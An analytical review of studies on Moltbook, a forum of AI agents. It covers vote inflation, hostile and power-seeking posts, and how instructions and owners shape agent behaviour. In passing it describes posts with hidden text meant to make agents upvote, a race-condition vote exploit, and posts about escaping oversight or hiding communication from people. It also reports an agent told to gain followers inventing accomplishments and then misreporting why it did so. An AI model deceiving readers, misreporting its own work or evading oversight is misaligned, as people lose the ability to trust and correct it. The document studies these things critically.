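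*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined what authors on Moltbook wrote before and after another user first challenged them in public, for example by asking for a source or saying they were wrong. It compared 234 challenged authors with a control group of 234 unchallenged authors who had previously written a similar amount in a similar style. The challenged authors showed no statistically clear change in how often they hedged, how often they challenged others, or how long their comments were.

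Criticism may still have had an effect. The estimated increase in hedging on Moltbook was 0.030, larger than in any of the five Reddit communities in the study. But with only 234 authors, an increase of that size could easily be chance.

Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as the Reddit data show. Challenged users' hedging increased more than that of similar users who had not been challenged, so they seemed to have learned something. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a sham date, a quarter of the way through each user's history before the real challenge. On average, the changes after the sham date were 1.6 to 2 times as large as those after the real one. Challenged users were already changing, so the challenge itself may have contributed little or nothing.

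The same check would work for upvotes. If similarity to the persona falls just as much after a randomly chosen post as after the most upvoted one, the votes are unlikely to be the cause. Feng and colleagues' data should be enough to run this check.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models respond to criticism they can see. They gave models a claim and told them that another user had replied. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could read a reply that challenged the claim, about 41% of its responses contained phrases typical of a concession or clarification, such as "fair point". The figure was 8% when it knew only that a reply existed and 7% when it read a neutral comment of the same length, so the increase was not due to the extra text.

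A model can use such a phrase without changing its position, and a vote count contains much less information than a written objection. But GPT-5.4 clearly reacted to feedback in its context window, so the lack of response to upvotes on Moltbook may be partly because agents rarely saw their scores.

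## Which posts won attention on Moltbook, and what were the votes rewarding?

Agents can learn from votes, and votes can reshape a feed, only if some kinds of post get more votes than others. The best-known evidence that this happened on Moltbook comes from the forum's first days, when hostile and power-seeking posts seemed to get far more votes than the rest. Some of those vote counts were almost certainly too high. In larger datasets, the author's standing predicts a post's votes better than any feature of its text that researchers have measured.

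### Did hostile posts win six times as many votes?

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February. A program searched them for wording typical of seven kinds of attack, such as hidden instructions to other agents, attempts to extract data, and anti-human rhetoric. Flagged posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for the others, and an average of 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8.

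A search for wording may not distinguish an attack from a discussion of one. One of the paper's examples, "The Scoreboard is Fake", reported a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code that readers could use to exploit it.

The averages are a bigger problem, because a few very high scores distort them. The top four posts scored between 585,886 and 730,718. Zhang, Mei and colleagues class all four as social engineering, which means manipulating readers into doing something harmful. The paper's figures work out to an average score of about 62 over all posts. This implies that the program flagged about 4% of posts, or 5,600, with a combined score of 1.74 million. The two highest-scoring posts had 1.46 million between them. If the program flagged both, the other flagged posts averaged about 50, slightly less than ordinary posts.

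The program can have flagged at most two of the four posts, since any three add up to more than 1.74 million. So the sixfold comparison seems to treat as ordinary at least two posts that the paper elsewhere calls attacks.

The difference in comments also depends on a few posts, though to a lesser extent. Three of the paper's examples of attacks drew a total of 16,364 comments, which would account for about 2.9 of the flagged posts' average of 8.0. Without them, flagged posts would still be ahead, averaging about 5.1 comments to 3.8.

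### Were the early vote counts real?

A score of 730,718 is hard to reconcile with one vote per agent, since the same dataset contains only 27,269 agents. Moltbook had many more registered accounts, and silent ones could have voted. But the post "The Scoreboard is Fake" described an easier way to get a high score. A server normally checks whether an account has already voted before recording its vote. If many requests arrive at once, they can all pass the check before the server records the first vote. The post's code exploited this fault, called a race condition, by sending 50 votes at the same time.

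Later data also suggest that the early counts were too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from the launch to 9 March. Together these posts had 3.2 million upvotes, and the most popular had 7,858. The figures from Zhang, Mei and colleagues imply about 8.5 million upvotes for roughly a tenth as many posts, and the top four posts account for a third of those upvotes. Moltbook may have since corrected the counts or deleted the most popular posts, or the later collection may have missed them.

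The documentation for the software package *aidaemon 0.2.1* contains what looks like a saved Moltbook post advertising a tool called Moltdocs, with 988,163 upvotes and three downvotes.

These doubts also apply to the forum's most famous example of vote-chasing. In early February, an account called SelfOrigin published a post whose title predicted that it "will get a lot of upvotes" and reach first place in the general submolt, and apologised for tricking agents into voting. The text congratulated upvoters on joining "a distributed reinforcement learning experiment". Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* reports that the post rose to the top of the leaderboard with 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments.

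Spinner and Illingworth think the post succeeded because agents tend to engage with confident, direct claims. This is plausible, since a prediction of upvotes can work as a suggestion to upvote, and language models often follow suggestions in the text they read. But nobody tested this explanation by publishing similar posts with and without the prediction.

SelfOrigin may also have known how to add votes. A second-hand account, The AI Times' *Moltbook security vulnerabilities exposed*, names SelfOrigin among the researchers who showed that bots could use race conditions to inflate engagement. I found no direct evidence that SelfOrigin did this to the self-predicting post. Still, the post's vote total is more than three times the highest in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data and almost equals the number of agents in the nine-day dataset. The post is therefore weak evidence about what agents like.

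### Did power-seeking posts do better?

PropensityLabs, a group that tests AI models for dangerous tendencies, looked for posts whose authors tried to gain influence on Moltbook itself. For PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, Google's Gemini model judged the 1,000 most upvoted posts in an early public dataset. It flagged 93 of them:

| Type of power-seeking | Posts |
|---|---|
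| Changing the forum's rules or structure to give agents more authority | 55 |
| Gaining resources, such as moderator powers or karma | 16 |
| Escaping human oversight or moderation | 8 |
| Protecting an account from bans or deletion | 7 |
| Hiding communication from people | 7 |

Among the top 1,000 Moltbook posts, the 9.3% flagged as power-seeking had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others and about twice as many comments. But this comparison leaves out every post outside the top 1,000. If 9.3% of all Moltbook posts were power-seeking, such posts were no more likely than others to reach the top. Checking this would require judging a random sample of all posts.

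One agent, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, so the result partly reflects one author's popularity. The categories also include strategies for accumulating karma, and authors who wrote about gaining karma may well have had more of it, whatever readers thought of power-seeking.

In the study, the 65 accounts that wrote flagged posts, about 0.5% of all authors, had received 64% of all upvotes on the forum but only 12% of the comments. Inflated votes would produce this kind of mismatch, and the data come from the period when the counts look least reliable.

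PropensityLabs' follow-up, *Humans on Moltbook*, estimated that people had written two-thirds of the top 1,000 posts and 54 of the 93 flagged ones. A language model's judgement of the writing made up 70% of each estimate, and statistics such as variation in sentence length the rest. Style is an uncertain guide to authorship, because a person can ask a model to write a post and then submit it.

If the estimates are right, 11.7% of the popular posts by AI were power-seeking, compared with 8.1% of those by people. PropensityLabs had no record of who cast the votes, so it used comments as a substitute. AI agents wrote 52% of the comments on flagged posts and under 40% of those on other posts. This suggests that agents found the flagged posts easier to respond to, but an agent can comment on a post without approving of it. The group's first study found no sign that agents exposed to power-seeking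 posts went on to write similar ones.

### What predicts votes across the whole forum?

In the much larger dataset that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, a post's length barely predicted its upvotes. The correlation was 0.063, so length accounted for about 0.4% of the variation. The correlation between containing a link and upvotes was 0.018.

Length did predict whether a post got any reaction. Only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer received a comment or an upvote, compared with 84.8% of those with 500 words or more. Posts with questions were 1.8 times as likely to get a reaction, and posts with emojis 1.6 times. These results are compatible with the weak correlation between length and number of upvotes, because a few posts with very high counts strongly influence that correlation, while a single comment counts as a reaction.

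The weak correlation is also compatible with the sixfold gap. When posts fall into two groups, the correlation between group and score is:

r = (difference between the averages / σ) × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of posts in the first group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary across all posts. For hostile posts in the nine-day data, the difference between the averages is 258 and p is about 0.04. The four highest-scoring posts alone make σ at least 3,700, so r is at most 0.014. Despite the large difference between the averages, hostility therefore predicted a post's score even less well than length did in the larger dataset.

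Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes on Moltbook carry no signal of quality. But length and links are poor measures of quality, so their correlations with votes can't rule out that voters preferred useful posts, or dramatic ones. Testing for those preferences would require someone to judge what the posts said.

Studies have found at most modest differences in upvotes between topics. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that posts on philosophical questions had 1.58 times as many upvotes as other posts with the same number of comments. Whether a post's tone was positive or negative made no clear difference. Posts about identity and consciousness drew more comments, but not more upvotes than other posts with the same number of comments. Comparing posts this way could hide part of a topic's appeal, since an interesting post may draw both comments and upvotes.

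The popular posts were also varied. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) grouped high-engagement posts from a 17-day period into 98 themes, including agent infrastructure, debates about autonomy, and finance. If votes had strongly favoured one kind of drama, these posts should have been more alike. But because the study covered only popular posts, it can't show which themes were more common among them than among all posts.

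An author's standing predicted upvotes better than any of these features. De Marzo and colleagues used rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme scores, and found that a post's upvotes had a correlation of 0.48 with its author's karma, 0.46 with the author's followers and 0.32 with the number of comments. Four measures of standing together explained 25% of the variation in upvotes, and adding the number of comments raised this to 41%.

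This could happen even if agents don't favour famous authors. An author's karma includes the votes on the post itself, so some correlation between the two is unavoidable. Authors who often write appealing posts will also have high karma, even if voters never look it up. Followers could matter more directly by giving a post a larger audience.

### Why votes and comments came apart

On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments have roughly ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes grew more slowly than the discussion:

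average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

Posts with ten times as many comments therefore had only about six times as many upvotes. The researchers tested four explanations. Downvotes made up only 0.31% of all votes, and their share was no higher in large discussions. The pattern remained when the researchers compared authors of similar standing and posts of the same age. Disagreement in the comments did not explain it either, since six features of the comments' text, including disagreement and questions, together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in votes.

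Those features describe the replies, so we can't learn much from them about whether voters cared about the post itself. But the result does show that a post with a busy discussion isn't necessarily popular on Moltbook, so an agent that learned to attract comments might not earn much karma.

The checklist may explain part of the separation because, as Zerhoudi and colleagues point out, it included commenting long before it included upvoting. This could also help explain why more than half of the posts in their study had no upvotes, compared with only 18% of the 757,146 posts that De Marzo and colleagues tracked for three days. The two groups of posts differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checklist's effect. If the checklist was the cause, though, many of the additional votes reflect a new instruction rather than better posts.

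### Who held the karma?

Researchers often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σ |x_i − x_j| / (2 × n² × x̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of agents, x_i is agent i's karma, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average karma. If every agent has the same karma, G is 0. If one agent has all the karma, G is 0.9 in a group of ten and approaches 1 as the group grows.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found very high inequality, but they give two values for several quantities, one in the main text and one with a chart:

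| Quantity | In the text | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for upvotes per post | 0.776 | 0.779 |
| Gini coefficient for upvotes per agent | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| Gini coefficient for karma | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Correlation between karma and activity | 0.050 | 0.089 |

The last pair may describe different groups, since the chart shows only the 20 agents with the most karma. The differences don't affect the overall pattern, in which half of the agents had one point of karma or less while the average was 29.

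Upvotes were even more concentrated in early data. Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found that 10% of posts had received 96.64% of all upvotes. That implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87 for posts, well above either value in the table. Inflated scores on a few early posts would produce this kind of concentration.

The account with the most karma can't have earned it all from the votes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. It had about 235,000 points but only four posts, and no post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone allocated the karma from outside the normal system. It could also be left over from inflated counts or deleted posts. Either way, an agent that studied the most successful accounts to learn what readers liked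 would be learning partly from errors.

### Do some language models write more engaging posts?

Agents may also differ in popularity because they run on different models. Moltbook's public data don't reliably show which model wrote a post, so Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a small simulated forum to test the effect of the model. They copied personas from real Moltbook agents and assigned them to five models with 20 to 32 billion weights each. They then reran the simulation with the same personas on different models.

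Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their fair share of comments and drew the most comments in 94% of the runs that included them. Agents running on Mistral's Magistral-Small drew the fewest. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. With four models in the simulation, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%.

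The advantage seems to come from writing style. The style that drew the most comments was closest to that of gpt-oss-20b, whose characteristic phrases include "audit trail" and "tamper evident". It was roughly the opposite of the style of GLM-4, a Chinese model that often uses phrases such as "resonates deeply". So neither warm approval nor drama attracted replies in this experiment.

Agents in the simulation could comment but not vote, and De Marzo and colleagues' results show that comments are an unreliable substitute for votes. The models were also much smaller than today's best. Even so, the experiment shows that one agent can consistently draw more attention than another without learning anything from its audience. The advantage was present in the first quarter of each run and shrank slightly afterwards. On a real forum, an observer who didn't know which models the agents used could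 mistake that advantage for skill at winning engagement.

### What the feed showed to voters

Agents can vote only on posts they find, so votes also depend on what the feed shows them. *Hot* lists on forums usually combine a post's votes with its age. A typical formula adds the logarithm of the votes to a bonus for newer posts, so every tenfold increase in votes offsets a fixed number of hours of age. If that number is 12, a post with 700,000 votes ranks above any post with seven votes published less than two and a half days after it.

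Moltbook's list changed much more slowly. Security researchers at Zenity Labs report in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* that some posts stayed at the top for more than 17 days. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the average post received 99.4% of its three-day upvotes within its first day. When a list hardly changes, agents keep seeing the early winners, including any that won through inflated votes, and new votes have little influence on what other agents see.

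Popularity also helps to predict which submolts agents will join. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* tested nine methods that used data from the first nine weeks to predict which new submolts an agent would post or comment in during the tenth. Each method suggested ten submolts per agent. Suggesting the busiest submolts produced at least one correct answer for 4.4% of agents, and the most sophisticated methods reached only about 4.6%. Information from agents' personas added nothing useful.

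When the researchers ranked submolts by the karma earned there instead of by activity, the success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.4%. This might mean that agents go where posts earn votes. But karma could also distinguish submolts with real readers from those full of automated posts, and popular submolts are easier to find. The researchers had no record of which posts each agent had seen, so they couldn't tell whether agents preferred popular submolts or just saw them more often. Even the best method was wrong about most agents.

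### How selection can change a forum without vote-chasing

A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the effect of a ranked feed can be. Suppose 10% of posts are dramatic, and votes push them up the feed so that each gets five times as many views as an ordinary post. In general, if p is the share of posts that are dramatic and each gets v times the views, their share of all views is:

s = (v × p) / (v × p + 1 − p)

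With p = 0.1 and v = 5, this gives 0.5/1.4, or 36%. A visitor who reads the feed will therefore think drama is more than three times as common as it is.

If agents now imitate what they read, so that 36% of new posts are dramatic, those posts get 74% of the next round's views by the same formula. After another round of copying, dramatic posts get 93% of the views, although no author has pursued votes or looked at a score.

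Agents do sometimes copy in this way. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied thousands of agents on a small public wiki and found that most of their collective patterns were explained by agents copying whatever they could see, although no agent remembered anything for more than about an hour.

Copying on Moltbook was probably much weaker than in the example, since Li, Li and Zhou found that agents' posts did not shift in a common direction. If only a fifth of new posts reflect what agents have just read and the rest keep the original mix, dramatic posts level off at about 19% of all posts but get 53% of the views. Someone reading the feed would then get the impression that drama had taken over, even though the mix of posts had changed only modestly.

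A programmer who publishes as ostegm spent a weekend browsing Moltbook and felt that posts about consciousness and the independence of agents were everywhere. When ostegm counted the posts, consciousness appeared in only 13% of them and independence in 15%. The feed may have shown these posts more often than others, but the analysis did not measure that. Posts about machine consciousness are also easier to remember than requests for help with a script, which may explain part of the impression.

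## How much of the behaviour came from instructions and from human operators?

People wrote most of the instructions given to Moltbook's agents. The forum's operators wrote the checklist, and each owner either wrote the files that define an agent's character or kept the default ones. Some owners also prompted particular posts or explicitly asked their agents to seek popularity. Instructions clearly changed what agents did, but outsiders usually can't tell who or what was behind a post, so it is hard to say how much of the forum's behaviour the instructions explain.

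### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions?

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They compared successive copies and found six changes. They treated each as a natural experiment, in which researchers study a change they did not make. They compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after it, except that the last change had only four days after it because their data ended on 9 March.

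| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts that got a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps for an agent's first 24 hours | First-day posts and comments fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the general submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
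| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Each change applied to the whole forum at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. This is a serious weakness because Moltbook was also changing quickly for other reasons.

On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new submolt. First-day activity then fell by 88%. Almost all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 to 0.4 per agent, while posts went from 3.8 to 3.6. A limit of 20 comments could lower the average that far only if a few new agents had been writing nearly all of them. The average of 3.6 posts is above the limit of three, which suggests that Moltbook did not enforce that limit consistently.

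Comments were collapsing across the forum at the same time. They peaked at 2.2 million in one day in the first week of February but fell to fewer than 10,000 a day by 11 February, while agents were mass-producing posts. The caps may well have reduced commenting, but part of the 88% probably reflects this wider collapse.

The fall in cryptocurrency posts is also hard to attribute to the ban. Their number in the general submolt dropped by 83%, but their share of posts there only went from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts there therefore fell by about 79%, from roughly 35,000 a day to 7,500, which the ban can't explain.

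### Do hard limits work better than advice?

Zerhoudi and colleagues' results do not fit well with their conclusion that hard limits change what agents do and that agents ignore "soft guidance" until it becomes a step in the checklist.

The clearest hard limit was the maths puzzle introduced on 25 February. Agents wrote far more posts after it, and the share that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. But the puzzle kept many posts out of view. The share that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so the number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

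The cryptocurrency ban, which the paper treats as a hard limit, was a sentence in skill.md. The redesign of about 1 March also mostly changed wording. The new checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while," to which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in posts. If they are right, this advice had one of the largest effects in the study.

But the redesign came right after a surge in posting, and the fall may have been the end of that surge. Even after the fall, agents were writing 45% more posts a day than in the week before 25 February. The date of the redesign is also uncertain. The researchers split their data at 5 March, the date of the first archived copy of the new checklist. If Moltbook introduced the checklist on 1 March, the "before" period includes several days when agents were already following it.

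The new checklist also told agents to upvote every post or comment they "genuinely enjoy", but this did not quickly change how they voted. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, while the share of comments with one rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasise that the rise for comments is a 10.7% relative increase, but it is less than half a percentage point. Four days may have been too short to see the full effect, and upvotes were more common in De Marzo and colleagues' later data.

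Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the agents' agreeable tone and similar vocabulary to the underlying models, because both persisted through all six changes. But none of the changes they describe included an instruction to write in a different tone, so the results don't show whether instructions can change an agent's style.

### Did people prompt the viral posts?

An owner can also step in and ask for a particular post. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect this from the timing of posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

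CoV = σ / μ

μ is the average interval between an agent's posts, and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of 0.18. Intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give 1.44. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The results changed a lot between two versions of the paper, dated five days apart:

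| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Minimum number of posts | 3 | 5 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

In Li's earlier version, irregular accounts also used more promotional language and more often had owners with no followers on X. Neither pattern held in the later version, for which Li added four days of data and stopped using the times of comments. Both versions leave out most of the forum's authors, since 82% had written fewer than five posts by 10 February.

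A more basic problem is that an agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. The schedule determines when it visits, but it doesn't have to post each time. If it posts at random on a share p of its evenly spaced visits, then:

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on one visit in ten has a CoV of 0.95, close to Li's threshold for human influence. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

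Moltbook's new schedule of 5 February could also make an agent that follows its instructions look irregular. Suppose an agent posts on every visit, at 10 four-hour intervals before the change and 50 half-hour intervals after it. The CoV of those intervals is 1.2, so Li's method would class the agent as human-influenced.

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of scripts that act in bursts. They found it in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active in March, counting both posts and comments. The busiest had a median interval of 0.012 seconds, much too fast for a person.

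One spam campaign shows how both readings can be partly right. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", all from accounts with very irregular timing. *When Agents Talk* traces 5,295 such posts to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator. On 31 January, 4,999 of them appeared within one minute. Someone almost certainly used a script to post them, though the message also said "AI Agents United – No more humans" and could look like thousands of agents demanding votes and turning against people. The same accounts published 1,884 greetings with hidden text designed to make other agents upvote and follow them.

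Li's main evidence for the timing method is a shutdown of about 44 hours in early February. When Moltbook restarted, every owner had to reconnect their agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high share of regular accounts after the restart to scheduled agents returning before people did.

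The shutdown could also have made agents look irregular. An agent that normally posts every four hours would have one interval of about 48 hours. If its other 19 intervals were regular, its CoV would be about 1.5. Unless Li's calculation left out the shutdown, agents that were active before and after it would tend to look human-influenced.

Li used the method to trace six themes that had made Moltbook famous, by finding the first post or comment that contained keywords for each theme. The first authors to write about consciousness, cryptocurrency and a joke religion called Crustafarianism had irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear group, but Li still considers that theme human-driven because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the shutdown. Li couldn't classify the first authors of the other two themes, secret languages and affectionate talk about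 "my human", from timing alone.

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence of human direction. Only 15.3% of the classified accounts were autonomous, so four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). Even if a person prompted the first post about consciousness, for example, they may have had nothing to do with the rest of the 14,783 posts and comments Li found on that theme.

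Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that he asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others on the site. This is only one agent, but it suggests that an owner doesn't have to dictate such comments.

Moltbook's operators had suggested some of the themes. Li found that skill.md suggested agents share "something you helped your human with today" and start a discussion about "AI/agent life". About 2.5% of posts closely matched these suggestions, and those posts averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts, although the unreliable early vote counts may have distorted the averages.

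Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so nobody can calculate its error rate. The security researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post. The timing of activity on the forum offers a little more evidence. Activity rises modestly between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, which *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* attributes to owners starting sessions. If people were prompting most posts, one might expect a larger rise, though owners in different time zones would smooth it out.

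### How much does an agent's persona matter?

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University avoided the problem of unknown authors by running their own agents. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, they put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Each agent ran about 400 sessions, and all were given the same checklist.

One agent had the default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it only in SOUL.md, the personality file. Another four used different models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The last four had different rules about memory and how freely to act. The table gives the lowest and highest result in each group.

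| Measure | Default agent | Personalities | Models | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per post or comment | 92 | 9–261 | 96–216 | 66–93 |
| Question marks per 100 sentences | 7.8 | 0–23.4 | 0–2.6 | 5.0–18.6 |
| Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | 10.8 | 3.2–32.7 | 13.6–20.2 | 4.8–7.0 |
| Submolts used | 8 | 4–9 | 1–6 | 4–11 |

The personality file had the largest effect on length and style, but not on where agents posted. Wilson and colleagues write that the choice of model had surprisingly little effect on this, though the agents running on Sonnet and GPT used only one submolt each, while the default agent used eight.

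The experiment had only one agent for each condition, so it can't show how much two identical agents would have differed by chance. The personalities were also extreme. The file for Oracle, the agent that averaged nine words, included a statement that one precise sentence beats a paragraph and an instruction never to ask questions. The results show that agents follow explicit directions about style, but an ordinary persona might matter less than the choice of model.

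The agents with different personalities all ran on the same version of Gemini, yet one used about ten times as many phrases of disagreement as another. The count is rough because it includes words such as "but" and "however". Still, the agreeable tone on Moltbook is probably not a fixed property of the models, since a few lines in a file can change it.

The default personality file may also help explain why agents write so much about themselves. Identity and memory are among the most common subjects on the forum, and the file covers both. It begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," and later says that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its memory. Unless the owner edits the file, the agent reads this before it sees any posts. Researchers could test whether the text has this effect by changing only those lines.

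Owners may influence their agents without writing any instructions for Moltbook. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features such as topics, emotions and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents had no public profile description. Luo and colleagues think agents pick up these habits in everyday use, by reading their owners' messages and files.

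But an agent without a public description may still have a detailed SOUL.md, which outsiders can't see. The comparison also included tweets that owners wrote after their agents had joined Moltbook, so an owner who was excited about the forum and tweeted about AI would have seemed more like their agent. Still, the resemblance suggests that attention-seeking might also reach the forum through owners who write for attention on X and pass that style on to their agents.

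### Owners who ask for popularity

Some agents were openly built to be popular. ClawdBond, one of the most central accounts in the network that Li and colleagues mapped, described itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma", meaning gaining it as fast as possible. The profile doesn't show whether the owner or the agent wrote this.

In one case, the goal of earning karma came from a human. A developer who publishes as darkmatter2222 wrote a program, also called *Moltbook*, that runs an agent designed for "karma optimization". According to its description, the program draws on an analysis of more than 100,000 comments and uses a language model to score several candidates for each contribution. The description doesn't say how much karma the agent earned.

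ChatBotKit, a company that sells tools for building agents, published the logs of an agent called TheAlgorithmsFavoriteChild. The agent drafted a post whose title began "the algorithm does not know I exist yet" and described the draft as "transparently desperate for upvotes". Moltbook blocked the post because the owner hadn't finished setting up the account. The agent had read popular posts in the feed, but its name and persona are enough to explain the draft.

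Another owner told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise its followers, but only if it was comfortable doing so. In its first post, the agent claimed months of work on a problem that another copy of the model had spent about a day on. In its second, it described a coding task that the owner had never given it. Later it wrote that one of its programs had been running for three days, when it had been running for about an hour.

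When the owner asked about the inventions, the agent replied that it had been told to do what it wanted and had learned its growth tactics by seeing what succeeded. The owner remembered telling it to gain followers. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and here the agent left out the most important instruction. It may have learned some tactics on the forum, but its goal came from its owner, and it made its first invention before its posts had received any votes.

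### Obeying an order and acquiring an aim

An agent instructed to earn karma can write the same posts as one that learned to seek karma from votes. But the instruction should affect the agent's first post, and deleting the instruction and any notes the agent kept about it should end the behaviour. An agent that learned from votes should at first post like agents that can't see their scores, and start writing for approval only after seeing its own.

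An agent that follows its owner's instructions may still learn from its scores which posts achieve the owner's goal. If an agent told to seek karma switches to writing about consciousness after a post on the subject does well, it has learned a tactic from the votes, but its owner still set the goal.

An owner can remove an instruction to seek attention by editing a file, but an aim the agent picked up from vote scores could return for as long as the agent kept seeing them. Scores could also affect far more agents, because an instruction reaches only one owner's agents, while a forum's scores could influence any agent that reads them, including those whose owners never wanted attention.

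## How can one tell conversation from the pursuit of exposure?

An agent in a conversation bases what it writes on what somebody else has written, while an agent pursuing exposure writes whatever is likely to bring votes, comments or followers. A single reply can do both, so reading a thread rarely shows whether an agent was pursuing exposure. Moltbook has little conversation by most measures, but that doesn't mean its agents were chasing votes. Telling the two apart requires experiments that researchers have not yet run on a forum.

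In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) looked for observable signs, such as agents replying to each other repeatedly, rather than guessing at motives. On that approach, conversation has four signs: replies depend on what they answer, authors return to their threads, exchanges go both ways, and the participants' later writing changes.

### Do authors return, and do exchanges go both ways?

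In 91.4% of threads with at least one comment (474,644 of 519,297), the thread's author wrote none of the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as the share of post authors who never return to their own threads, but it is a share of threads, so an agent that posted a thousand times and never came back could count a thousand times. In 85.6% of the threads, nobody replied to any comment.

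Both figures are probably somewhat too high. Moltbook's API did not return deep threads in full, and the researchers collected complete copies of only 7,243 busy threads. The data for the other threads could be missing nested replies, including authors' answers to commenters.

To measure whether exchanges go both ways, researchers calculate reciprocity:

reciprocity = 2M / E

A link means that one agent has replied to another at least once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 links and 18,855 pairs of agents in which each had replied to the other. Each such pair contains two links, so 3.3% of links were reciprocated. Holtz used the same measure on the forum's first three and a half days and got a much higher figure.

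| Measure | First 3.5 days (Holtz) | First 40 days (Zerhoudi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | 3.3% |

A few mass commenters can greatly lower reciprocity. Suppose one account comments on posts by 10,000 agents and gets no answer, while ten other pairs of agents talk to each other. Reciprocity is then 20/10,020, or 0.2%, even though twenty agents are in conversation. Moltbook had accounts like this. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, found that 1% of agents wrote 76% of the posts and comments in its 100 largest submolts. Many agents also stopped posting, so they couldn't answer later comments. Of those with at least five posts or comments in the 40-day data, 92.7% had fallen silent more than two days before the end.

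Comparisons with people also need care. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 30–60% for human communities and 22% for Twitter, both taken from earlier papers. The Twitter figure is for mutual follows rather than replies. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) takes a sounder approach by applying the same measures to Moltbook and Reddit.

The agents' threads resemble human threads more in shape than in depth. De Marzo and colleagues found that the balance between direct comments and nested replies stayed about the same as discussions grew, as it does in human threads. They could check this only in discussions with fewer than 100 comments.

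### Do replies depend on what they answer?

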